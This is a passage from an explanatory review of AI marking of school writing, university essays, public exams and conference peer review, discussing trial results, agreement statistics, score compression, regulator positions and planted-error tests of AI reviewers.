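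Other researchers have found that language models compare better than they mark, though not always. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment by Shibata and Miyamura on essays by learners of English. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, comparing essays reached a QWK of 0.633, while marking them one at a time reached only 0.021. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study in which practising lawyers judged answers written at three levels of quality. Their comparisons recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely did. GPT-5.4 also matched the lawyers' ordering more closely when it compared answers than when it scored them. On US law exams, however, an AI judge that compared answers using the rubric did no better than one that used it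 to give marks.

### The trials

The first large trial took place in early 2025. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* reported that 5,251 Year 7 pupils (aged 11 and 12) from 44 schools wrote a short non-fiction piece about improving the environment. Teachers made 3,640 comparisons, and the AI agreed with 81% of them. In the company's previous Year 7 assessment, which had only human judges, the judges agreed with each other 87% of the time.

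No More Marking's *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?* reports similar results for Year 6, the last year of primary school. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a much larger assessment that followed in autumn 2025.

| Assessment | Pieces of writing | Schools | Human decisions | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 7, early 2025 | 5,251 | 44 | 3,640 | 81% |
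| Year 6, summer 2025 | 3,851 | 73 | 3,825 | 82% |
| Years 7–9, autumn 2025 | about 70,000 | 177 | 133,983 | 83% |

A coin toss would agree with a teacher half the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so 81% agreement is a kappa of only about 0.62, and 87% is about 0.74.

No More Marking also counts agreement in an unusual way. It told a reader that it first builds one scale from all the decisions, most of them by AI, and then counts a teacher's choice as an agreement if the essay the teacher preferred has the higher score. Like a median rating, a score based on about 20 decisions is easier to agree with than a single judge. Each teacher's choice also slightly affects the scale used to check it. The 87% for human judges is a fair benchmark only if the company calculated it the same way.

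Agreement also depends on how close the essays are in quality. In No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, a teacher in Stratford-upon-Avon judged the work of 26 Year 9 pupils alongside the AI and agreed with it only 62% of the time. The company attributes this to the pupils' similar ability, which made many pairs nearly equal. That is plausible, but with only 26 human decisions the margin of error is nearly 20 points either way. Agreement varies by subject too. It was 77% in a national history assessment with just over 4,000 pupils.

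### What the largest disagreements turned out to be

A judge that agreed with teachers 83% of the time would be useless if the other 17% included absurd decisions. The company therefore measures each disagreement by the gap between the two essays' scores. If a teacher prefers an essay with 643 points to one with 644, the disagreement hardly matters. In the autumn 2025 assessment, half of the 22,913 disagreements involved gaps of 15 points or less, and 90% involved gaps of 45 or less. Only 324, or 0.24% of the human decisions, involved a gap of more than 80 points, which is two standard deviations.

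When the company's staff reviewed the largest disagreements between the teachers and the AI, they concluded that the teachers were wrong. Some had clicked the wrong button, and others had been put off by bad handwriting, which does not affect the AI because it judges a typed transcription. In the largest disagreement, the AI preferred a piece that was hard to read in handwriting but clearly good once typed out. Schools Week reported that some teachers in the first trial changed their minds when they looked again. By October 2025, after nearly 200,000 pieces of writing, No More Marking attributed every really big disagreement to human error.

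No More Marking has since found errors by the AI, mostly in the transcriptions. Its *AI handwriting transcriptions* explains that the AI can transcribe a young child's loops and dots as a complex sentence, which then wins comparisons it should lose. *What to do if you spot an AI error* adds that the AI sometimes misjudges unusual work, such as a very short answer where an essay was expected. Because of the transcription errors, the company does not use AI to judge the writing of Year 1 pupils, who are five or six.

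These errors make the earlier finding harder to interpret. An untidy essay could get a high AI score and a low opinion from the teacher either because the teacher undervalued it or because the AI improved it while transcribing it. Someone has to check the transcription against the page word by word to find out which happened. The reviewers also worked for the company and knew which choice was the AI's. The test would be stronger if outside examiners read the disputed pairs without knowing this. They would also need to read some undisputed pairs to find mistakes that the AI and the teachers share.

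### Why people still make a tenth of the decisions

No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons and teachers 10%. For a class of 30, the teacher makes 30 of the 300 comparisons, so the teacher reads each essay about twice and the AI reads it about 18 times. At 30 seconds per comparison, the teacher's share takes 15 minutes. The company estimates that comparative judgement without AI would take two and a half hours, and traditional marking five hours.

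The human decisions provide a continuing check on the AI. No More Marking's *What do you prefer* argues that a single check before launch is not enough, because a model that works well at first may get worse once pupils learn what it rewards. In an interview for Eedi's *Five Things I Learned from Daisy Christodoulou About AI and Assessment*, Christodoulou, No More Marking's director of education, gave two more reasons for people to keep reading pupils' work. Pupils are less likely to try to trick the system if they know a person will read what they write, and reading it makes teachers better at their job.

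The company promotes the two human readings as twice what an essay gets in traditional marking. At 30 seconds for each pair of essays, however, two readings give an essay about half a minute of human attention, compared with the ten minutes the company allows for marking it. That may be enough to notice a very high score on a very weak essay. It would not reveal a trick that earned a pupil an extra 15 points, because half of all disagreements are that small. To find such a trick, the company would have to look for patterns across many disagreements, such as the AI choosing the longer essay more often than teachers do.

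Schools can also choose to use AI judges alone. In *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking’s AI tool*, Davies interviewed four teachers in her group of schools and reported that two teachers in the group had used AI for every comparison and were satisfied. Using AI alone would break the rules for official qualifications such as GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at 16. *Principles of AI use in marking*, from the exams regulator Ofqual, confirms that AI may not be the only means of deciding a student's mark.

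A reader told No More Marking that pupils who challenge a result will question their score rather than a particular comparison, and that the tenth of decisions made by people is too few to produce a human-only score. An essay with two human comparisons can only have won none, one or both. In reply to an earlier comment, Christodoulou had said that staff could review every disagreement and overturn the AI's errors. The company's guide for parents now offers a fuller remedy, in which a school deletes the AI's decisions and has people judge the work again.

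### Evidence that the scores measure writing

In April 2026, Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon, the company's founder, reviewed its first year with AI judges in *The black box of AI assessment*. They accept that scores can be consistent without measuring the quality of writing. Besides agreement with teachers, they offer two kinds of evidence that the AI's scores do measure it.

The first is growth with age, which in children's writing is known to be quick at first and then slower. When AI judged the work of Australian pupils in Years 2 to 6, the scores followed this curve almost exactly. Arbitrary decisions would not have produced this. But older children also write more, so a judge that counted words might well have produced a similar curve.

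Scores from different sessions provide better evidence, particularly when people judged one of the sessions. In the first trial, 2,297 pupils had taken a similar assessment the previous September, and their two scores correlated at 0.65. The company had earlier found a correlation of 0.58 between two human-judged assessments, in May and September. In autumn 2025, about 23,000 pupils aged seven and eight in a Year 3 assessment had scores from February, when teachers made all the decisions. The February scores correlated strongly with the autumn scores, whether AI or people had produced the autumn ones.

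Almost half the schools in that Year 3 assessment chose AI judges, and the rest did not. The average score was 493 in both groups. Christodoulou and Wheadon call this a natural experiment, but because the schools made the choice themselves, those that opted for AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The AI-judged scores were less spread out than the human-judged ones, with a standard deviation of 39 compared with 46, and the company is not sure why. If the only cause were less random error in the AI's decisions, its scores should also have matched the February scores more closely. A correlation of 0.70 in the human-judged schools would then correspond to about 0.83 in the AI-judged schools, assuming the two groups of pupils were equally varied. Christodoulou and Wheadon describe the two correlations as "remarkably similar", so less error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.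 The AI may have separated the strongest and weakest writers less clearly than teachers did, or the schools that chose it may have had fewer very strong or very weak writers.

All of these figures come from a company that sells the service. The independent research covers related questions. A 2018 Ofqual study that the company cites found that four comparisons per essay were as reliable as traditional marking, but its judges were people. Davies's interviews are evidence that the system saves teachers time, but they do not show whether its scores are right. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves want to compare the AI's scores with reading and mathematics tests, which would show how the scores relate to measures other than judgements of writing.

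### Objections

The act of comparing essays may have little to do with the success of comparative judgement. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher studied GCSE English essays that examiners had both compared and marked several times. They tested how well each set of scores predicted the pupils' results in other assessments. Using several markers and adjusting the marks with a statistical model each improved the predictions. They concluded that the number of judgements per essay and the statistical modelling could explain any advantage of comparative judgement, and that putting two essays side by side did not make an individual judgement more valid.

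No More Marking already attributes part of the advantage of comparisons to the number of judgements, and extra judgements by AI cost little. A school that only wants good scores may not care where the advantage comes from. But the finding weakens the company's case against AI marking, because setting a correlation of 0.5 for marks against one of more than 0.7 for comparisons is unfair if each essay had one mark and 20 comparisons. A fair test would have the same AI model mark each essay 20 times and put the marks through a statistical model too. The company argues that even if marks did equally well, comparisons would make it easier for people to check the AI.

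Pupils may also learn to write for the judge. Christodoulou told Eedi that, for this reason, she would prefer a model with 80% agreement that ignored length to one with 95% agreement that relied on it. In April 2026, she wrote that she had tried and failed to think of a way to get an undeserved top mark from the AI. This is weak evidence, since thousands of pupils with a grade at stake would try many more things than one person can think of. Most of the assessments so far have mattered little to pupils' futures, so they have had little reason to try to trick the AI. The company plans to test the system with deliberate attacks.

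AI judging could narrow teaching even if nobody cheats. A teacher from Albany, New York, responding to No More Marking's report on the first trial, worried that AI would increase the value placed on standardised writing and put young writers "into boxes". Human comparative judgement offers some protection because teachers value different things, so an unusual essay may reach a reader who likes it. Much of that variety disappears when AI makes 18 of the 20 judgements. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that AI judges agree with one another more than people do, which makes the scores more reliable but may disadvantage unusual essays. They list the effect on teaching among the questions they have yet to study.

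The Albany teacher also feared that teachers would lose their skill in judging writing. The company replies that teachers still make a tenth of the decisions, but one school using the system said its teachers had seen very few pieces of writing and struggled to get a sense of the year group's progress. The school now plans to use AI for at most half of the judgements of its youngest writers. Pupils in the Stratford class said that having a person read their work mattered more to them than they had expected, and that they could accept the AI's comments only if they knew their teacher agreed.

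## Marking university essays and public examinations

British universities usually mark essays out of 100, and the marks determine a student's degree class. A First starts at 70, an upper second at 60, a lower second at 50 and a Third at 40. An AI judge therefore has to place each essay correctly on this scale, which it cannot do by comparing essays in pairs alone.

### The OpRaise study

OpRaise, a project led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, tested three models on 761 pieces of undergraduate psychology work, most of them essays. The University of Cambridge published the main results in May 2026. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with a fuller analysis.

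The essays came from 125 volunteers at three universities, who had submitted them for their degrees between 2022 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each essay separately, without seeing any human-marked examples. The researchers first tried 27 sets of instructions on a fifth of the essays. They varied how much of the rubric a model received, whether it was told how common each degree class was, and whether it had to assess each criterion or choose a class before giving a mark. For each model, they kept the set that produced the smallest errors.

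The main results are for a weighted average of the three models' marks:

| University | Essays | Same degree class as lecturer | Average difference in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The AI's agreement with lecturers on degree class is less impressive than it looks. Of the Cambridge essays that Corsi and colleagues kept for the final test, 53% had a mark in the 60s. A program that gave every essay 65 would therefore have matched the lecturer's class only ten points less often than the AI did. At Manchester Metropolitan, the program would have matched 36% of the time and the AI matched 35%. The AI's marks did contain some information about quality, since its QWK was above the 0 that the program would have scored.

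Each essay had only one mark, so the study could not measure how closely two lecturers would have agreed. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the correlation between two markers' scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. Cambridge's 0.65 is within this range, Nottingham's 0.50 is near the bottom, and Manchester Metropolitan's 0.36 is below it. Because the range is so wide, even the Cambridge result could be well below the correlation between two Cambridge lecturers' marks.

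Of the three models, GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. The best instructions differed between models. Giving the models the full rubric, which most lecturers would probably do first, improved none of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks.

### Agreement between runs and between models

When the models marked 100 of the essays again over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Corsi and colleagues later had each model mark 165 essays five times. The least consistent model put about 13% of them in more than one degree class.

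The models also agreed with one another much more than with lecturers. QWK was above 0.74 for every pair of models, and all three gave the same degree class to 56% of the essays. They agreed most with one another at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the lecturers. A university that used a second model to check the first would learn little about whether a lecturer would give the same mark.

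### Score compression

All three models bunched their marks near the middle of the scale. The researchers measured this compression by dividing the standard deviation of each model's marks by that of the lecturers' marks. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's marks were as spread out as the lecturers'. The ratios ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

Suppose a judge puts essays in exactly the right order but halves each one's distance from 61, which is close to the average AI mark in the study:

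| Lecturer's mark | Class | AI mark | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | First | 68 | Upper second |
| 63 | Upper second | 62 | Upper second |
| 55 | Lower second | 58 | Lower second |
| 45 | Third | 53 | Lower second |
| 35 | Fail | 48 | Third |

This judge would give a First only to essays worth at least 79 and a comfortable pass to a failing essay worth 35, yet the rank correlation would still be 1. Compression also affects a whole degree more than random error does, because random errors tend to cancel out over many essays, whereas a student who regularly deserves 75 would lose marks nearly every time.

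The real errors at the extremes were larger than in this example. Essays that lecturers had given a First received 11.9 marks too few on average, and those they had marked below 50 received 11.6 too many. Essays they had marked at 60 to 64 received only 1.7 too few. When lecturers' marks for two essays differed by 10, a model's marks differed by 2.5 to 3.

A second lecturer's marks would also tend to be closer to the average on essays that the first lecturer marked very high or very low. Suppose two lecturers' marks both average 65, are equally spread out and correlate at 0.6. An essay that the first lecturer gives 80 will get about 74 from the second on average, because a very high mark is often partly luck. Some of the AI's 12-mark shortfall on Firsts presumably has the same cause. But the AI's marks were also less spread out overall than the first lecturer's, which would not be true of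 the second lecturer's marks.

The researchers chose the instructions that gave the smallest squared errors, which may have added to the compression. A judge that can't reliably predict the lecturers' marks can reduce these errors by keeping its own marks near the average. If its marks correlate with the lecturers' at 0.5, its squared error is smallest when its marks are half as spread out as theirs.

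Telling the models about compression and asking them to use the whole scale did not make any of them more accurate. Correcting the marks afterwards is also difficult. In the example above, doubling each AI mark's distance from 61 would recover the lecturer's mark, apart from rounding, but with real marks it would also double any other errors. Corsi and colleagues found that adding 3.9 to all of Claude's marks, which were too low on average, reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the lecturers' spread raised QWK from 0.46 to 0.49 but increased the average error to 7.6. A university would have to choose between a realistic share of Firsts and smaller errors for the typical student.

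Training a model on human scores may work better than instructing it. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) studied a test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock and clinicians score the drawing from 0 to 5. Language models gave too few 0s and 5s, and showing GPT-5 thirty scored drawings did not fix this. The best image models trained on human-scored drawings came much closer to the spread of the human scores.

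### Why averaging the models did not help

Averaging several models' marks reduces the errors that differ from model to model, but not the errors they share. If a lecturer gives an essay 75 and three models give it 63, 64 and 65, the models' average is 64, still 11 marks below the lecturer's. All three models compress the range of marks in much the same way, so averaging cannot remove the compression.

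Their remaining errors overlapped as well. If three models have errors of the same typical size σ, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

If the models' errors were independent, averaging their marks would reduce the typical error by 42%. But Corsi and colleagues found that, after allowing for the lecturer's mark, the correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.78. At a correlation of 0.76, averaging reduces the typical error by only about 8%. The weighted average was not reliably more accurate than the best single model at any of the three universities, although using it meant the researchers did not have to guess which model would be best.

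Overlapping errors do not prove that the models share a bias, because the human mark may be wrong. If a tired lecturer gave a good essay 58 and all three models gave it 66, the study would count three errors in the same direction. Several independent human marks for each essay would show how often this happened.

### Length and vocabulary

In the May report, the models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more words that connect ideas. The links between these features and the lecturers' marks were mostly negligible. The later analysis, however, grouped 33 overlapping measures into six broader ones, and length and density of information then predicted the lecturers' marks about as strongly as the AI's. A rich vocabulary also predicted both. Only the measure of sentence complexity and readability predicted the AI's marks but not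 the lecturers'.

The six measures and the university an essay came from together explained 39% of the variation in the averaged AI marks and 11% of the variation in the lecturers' marks. Part of this gap is expected, because a single lecturer's mark contains random variation that no feature of the text can predict. The result for sentence complexity is harder to dismiss. A student who learned of it could gain marks by writing longer sentences, and students whose first language is not English might lose marks for writing plain ones.

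### What the OpRaise study leaves open

The low agreement at Manchester Metropolitan could mean that the models marked badly there, that the lecturers disagreed with one another more, or both. Each essay had only one routine mark, so it is impossible to tell which.

The universities also set different kinds of work. Cambridge supplied only exam answers, and Manchester Metropolitan only coursework. The project's publications differ on whether Nottingham's work was all coursework or a mixture. In May, the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reported that the researchers suspected the range of marks, supposedly narrowest at Cambridge, explained the differences in accuracy. The October figures do not support this. Nottingham had the narrowest range, and the mix of marks explained only 12% of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan.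 Most of the gap remained when the researchers compared essays in the same degree class. The type of work, the students' writing and the lecturers' habits could each be responsible.

All of the work was in psychology, and none of the models was given examples of marked essays. A university might get better results by giving a model such examples or training it on them.

### Fifty bioscience essays

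Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, gave models marked examples. They used 50 essays by first-year bioscience students, each marked by one lecturer on seven criteria. ChatGPT-4o and the later GPT-5.1 Instant marked the essays through the ordinary chat website. One version of the test used a separate chat for each essay, and another put all the essays in the same chat. A third version added the lecturers' marks, and a fourth added both the marks and the written feedback.

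All the versions gave marks in a narrower range than the lecturers did, and the examples helped only a little. A weak essay that a lecturer had given 50 would get about 66 from the AI on average, and an excellent one given 80 would get about 67. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen essays with high and low marks, and some of those marks were probably a single lecturer's mistakes, which would exaggerate the effect.

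Putting all the essays in the same chat compressed the marks most and raised the average to about 73, compared with 66 from the lecturers. With a separate chat for each essay, GPT-5.1 Instant was 3.6 marks too harsh. The OpRaise models were also slightly harsh on average, so AI judges are not generally lenient. Individual marks differed more than the averages, from 24 marks below the lecturer's overall mark to 21 above.

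### Physics questions, plots and essays

Results vary even more between types of task. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared up to five models with human markers at Durham University. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation with people among the individual models:

| Task | Information given to the models | Rank correlation |
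|---|---|---|
| 1,151 school and textbook questions | No solution | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Same questions | Correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Same questions | False solution | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| 771 university exam questions | No solution | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,400 scientific plots | Scoring guidance and the student's notebook | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| 55 sets of five short essays | No guidance | −0.01 to 0.15 |
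| Same essays | Marking guidance | −0.10 to 0.05 |
| Same essays | Guidance and marked examples | −0.02 to 0.11 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the school, textbook and exam questions, so the results do not show how well the five models tested would mark students' answers. The models made some typical mistakes. When marking without a solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, often because a wrong number looked plausible. With a correct solution, this happened only twice, but the number of good answers that all five rejected rose from nine to twelve. One of these was 9.361 yards, where the textbook's answer was 9.4.

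The models' marks on the essays had almost no correlation with the human average, but the human markers hardly agreed with one another either. Five people marked each set, and the average rank correlation between pairs of markers was 0.05. A single marker's reliability was 0.035, and under the standard formula for averages, the reliability of five markers' average was still only about 0.15. Even a judge that perfectly detected the quality that the markers agreed on could expect a correlation of only about 0.39 with their average. The results therefore cannot show whether the models are bad at marking essays, but they suggest that these essays were a poor way to tell students apart, whether people or models marked them.

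Giving the models marked examples reduced their average error on the essays from about 13 marks to 3, less than half the typical difference between two human markers, but they ranked the essays no better than before. The models had learned from the examples what marks lecturers usually give, and since most of the essays had similar marks, they could keep the error small by giving nearly every essay a typical mark. A university that looked only at the average error would have concluded that the AI was a better marker than its staff.

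The essays are also an exception to score compression. Without examples, the models' combined marks were more spread out than the human marks, with a standard deviation of 11 compared with 6. Some of that spread may come from some models marking more harshly than others.

### Ofqual's position on public examinations

Ofqual, which regulates GCSEs, A levels and many vocational qualifications in England, set out its position on AI marking in January 2026. Its existing regulations rule out AI as the sole marker because Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person", as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) adds that AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but is promising for checking human marking and training examiners. European Union law classes AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk.

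Ofqual also argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that an AI judge's marks are valid. It distinguishes four claims a developer might make: that the AI predicts the mark a person would give, that it replicates human marking with all its faults, that it complements human marking by judging some aspects of the work better, or that it improves on human marking. Agreement alone supports only the first claim. Page's program, for example, could predict teachers' marks from features such as essay length.

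Two examiners usually disagree because of quirks that vary from one examiner to the next. An AI judge's disagreements with people may be systematic and affect every student who writes in a certain way. Ofqual therefore wants developers to look at the size and pattern of the errors, compare results for different groups of students, and investigate what the marks depend on. Its rules require marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in an answer, but an agreement figure cannot show whether a model ignored the second half of a particular student's essay.

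Finally, the evidence has to be specific to the qualification, including its students, the skills it tests and its question types. The differences between OpRaise's three universities, and between Durham's questions and essays, support this. Ofqual's claim that language models lack "true semantic understanding" is more open to dispute, but Ofqual's case does not depend on it, because a model that understood every essay could still give too few high marks.

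The strongest evidence in favour of AI marking came five months later. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 students' answers to mock GCSE questions. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently, so the study has the human comparison that OpRaise lacks. The best model in each subject agreed with the examiners more closely than they agreed with each other:

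| Subject | Best model | QWK with examiners | QWK between examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The models received only the question, the mark scheme, the student's answer and a one-line instruction, and they did little or no reasoning before giving a mark. Many cheaper models did nearly as well. The result for English is based on only eight questions and 899 answers, and picking the best model after seeing the results slightly overstates how well the AI did. All three researchers work for Medly AI, the company that wrote the mock exams. Their findings still make it hard to argue that AI cannot match examiners on GCSE answers. By Ofqual's reasoning, though, they show only that AI can predict examiners' marks on these mock exams, taken by students who had no reason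 to write for an AI judge.

### AI as a second marker

Ofqual would accept less evidence for an AI that checks human marks than for one that decides the marks itself, because a person would still be responsible for the result. The OpRaise team also sees a role for AI as a second marker. The lecturer and the AI would mark the same essay independently, and another person would review it if their marks differed widely. Many essays now get only one human mark, so even an imperfect check might catch mistakes.

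Compression would make a simple version of this check work badly. Suppose a university reviews every essay on which the two marks differ by at least 10. If a lecturer rightly gives an essay 75 and the AI gives it 63, the university will review it unnecessarily. If another essay deserves 75 but the lecturer gives it 62 and the AI gives it 63, the university won't review it and will miss the lecturer's mistake. The university would do better to check whether the AI's mark is unusual for an essay with that human mark, or whether the AI and the lecturer rank the essays very differently.

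Lecturers might also defer to the AI, especially when short of time. Hiding the AI's mark until they have entered their own would help. But a real second opinion adds work where only one person now marks each essay, so a university that wants to save money will be tempted to let the AI mark first and have the lecturer approve the result. The University of Exeter's *Guidance on AI in Marking and Feedback* allows AI to support academic judgement but not to replace it. The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* requires external examiners to see samples of AI-supported marking that counts towards a degree.

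### Marking as part of teaching

Some people object to AI marking because they see marking as part of the relationship between teacher and student, and more accurate AI would not satisfy them. OpRaise held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students, who described a "social contract" in which students put effort into their work and academics engage with it. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their essays. Marking also shows lecturers what their students have misunderstood and keeps their own judgement in practice. The researchers warn that a university that moved staff and money away from marking might find it hard to go back.

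The 25 participants were too few to represent three universities, and their views were mixed. Some thought AI could reduce the subjectivity of human marks, while many welcomed that subjectivity. When the researchers made human and AI feedback the same length, participants struggled to tell them apart, so the value they placed on human feedback did not depend only on its content.

This objection is stronger for universities than for public exams. A GCSE student never meets the examiner, who has no lessons to adjust after reading the script. Ofqual also writes of a social contract, but it means that students expect trained people to mark their exams fairly and expect to be able to challenge the result. An AI second marker could fit both kinds of contract, as long as a person still reads the work and can explain the mark.

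## AI reviews of research papers

Universities are still debating whether to add an AI second marker, but one large scientific conference has already tried something similar. Journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a paper before publication. A review tells the authors how to improve the paper and helps an editor or conference chair decide whether to accept it. At computer science conferences, which publish much of the field's research, reviewers usually give a score as well as written comments. An AI that writes useful comments may still score papers badly, so its comments and scores need separate tests.

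### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the first full-scale trial of official AI reviews, which AAAI, a major AI research conference, ran in autumn 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. AAAI had received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process.

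The system produced each review in five steps:

1. Software converted the PDF into text with simple formatting. The model received both versions, with guidance on when to rely on each.
2. The model went through the paper in five stages, looking for problems with its story (how it defines the problem), presentation, evaluations (whether the experiments are sufficient), correctness and significance (how it relates to earlier work). Each stage could use the results of the previous ones. The model could run Python code to check mathematics in the evaluations and correctness stages, and search the web for published research in the significance stage.
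3. The model combined its findings into a draft with a synopsis, a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references.
4. It criticised the draft, looking for unsupported claims, missing details and contradictions with the paper, and then revised it.
5. An automated critic checked the final review. A person inspected the critic's findings for concerns such as ethical problems, clues to the authors' identities and missing sections.

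The organisers put 30% of the papers through the five review stages and inspected the results before processing the rest. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, covered this by donating credits for its models. The cost per paper appears to exclude the work of the people who built the system and checked its output.

The AI reviews in AAAI's pilot gave no scores and did not recommend acceptance or rejection, and AAAI did not replace any human reviewers with them. The senior researchers who decided which papers went forward could read the AI reviews alongside the human ones. These restrictions limited the harm a bad AI review could do, but they also mean we can't tell from the pilot whether the AI would have chosen the same papers as people.

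### What authors and reviewers thought

Biswas and colleagues invited authors, reviewers and the senior researchers overseeing them to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). They did worse on the other three, as respondents thought them more likely to exaggerate minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

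Among the reviewers and senior researchers, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and the survey could not show whether those changes were for the better. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI was poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance, which make up much of what a conference has to assess.

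These ratings are weaker evidence than the number of responses suggests. The survey was voluntary, and the 575 authors' responses about AI reviews can cover at most 2.5% of the papers. People with strong feelings about AI reviewing may have been the most likely to answer. Respondents also knew which review the AI had written. Some objected to AI reviewing on principle, which may have lowered their ratings. Others may have been generous because they had expected less, and more than half said that the AI was more capable than they had expected.

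The mix of raters also differed between the AI and human reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate criticism of their own papers more harshly than other reviewers do, this would make the AI look better in the combined averages. The difference can't fully explain the AI's higher ratings, because Biswas and colleagues also compared ratings within each group and found a stronger preference for the AI among authors. OpenAI stands to gain if conferences adopt AI reviews, and the researchers who ran the survey had built the system, so an independent survey in which nobody knew who had written each review would be more convincing.

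### Errors planted in published papers

In the pilot's second test, Biswas and colleagues took papers from the previous year's conference, had a language model insert an error into each copy, and checked whether the AI review mentioned it. Because the researchers knew which error each review should mention, the test did not depend on anyone's opinion of the review. Human scores are a noisy reference because two reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

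The researchers made 783 altered papers, each with an error designed to test one of the five review stages. For comparison, a simpler system reviewed the same papers using a single set of instructions. Another model read every review and decided whether it explicitly identified the planted error.

| Type of error | Altered papers | Found by simple system | Found by full system |
|---|---|---|---|
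| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system did worst on significance, which fits the complaints in the survey. The stage that checks significance had found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review omitted some of them.

The test measured how many planted errors the system found, but not how many of its other criticisms were wrong. A system could therefore raise its score by listing every conceivable weakness, and authors would have to work through the list. The test also did not compare the system with human reviewers, who may well do badly at it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified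 an inserted flaw.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), mostly from the company Sakana AI, tested their own review system by planting errors in 257 conference papers, so that they could compare serious errors with trivial ones. For each paper, a model mapped the claims, evidence and methods and how they supported one another. The researchers then made 1,164 altered copies, each with one contradiction, placed at different distances from a main claim. A contradiction in a main claim has distance 0, and one in a minor experimental detail might be five or six links away on the map.

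Their system reads a paper three times, first for an outline, then for a detailed understanding, and finally to write the review. It found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of three earlier systems. It found fewer of the contradictions further from the main claims. Each system reviewed each paper several times, and a contradiction counted as found if any of those reviews mentioned it. Part of the advantage came from the model, Claude Sonnet 4. One of the earlier systems improved considerably when the researchers replaced its GPT model with Claude Sonnet 4. That model dates from 2025, so newer ones would probably find more.

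Real errors were much harder to find. Teo and colleagues also tested the systems on papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of a mistake. Their own system identified the stated mistake in 16% of these papers and raised a similar concern in 26%. Some of the drop may be because the systems were designed for machine learning, while the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics. Planted errors may also be easier to spot. People who read 50 of the planted contradictions judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the sentences around them. Scores on planted errors are useful for comparing two systems, but not for predicting how many real mistakes either will catch.

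### Do the scores match people's?

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and asks them to rate each paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. For *Just Ask the Model* (2026), Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues worked with The Unjournal to give GPT-5 Pro the same rubric and compare its ratings with the experts' on 45 papers.

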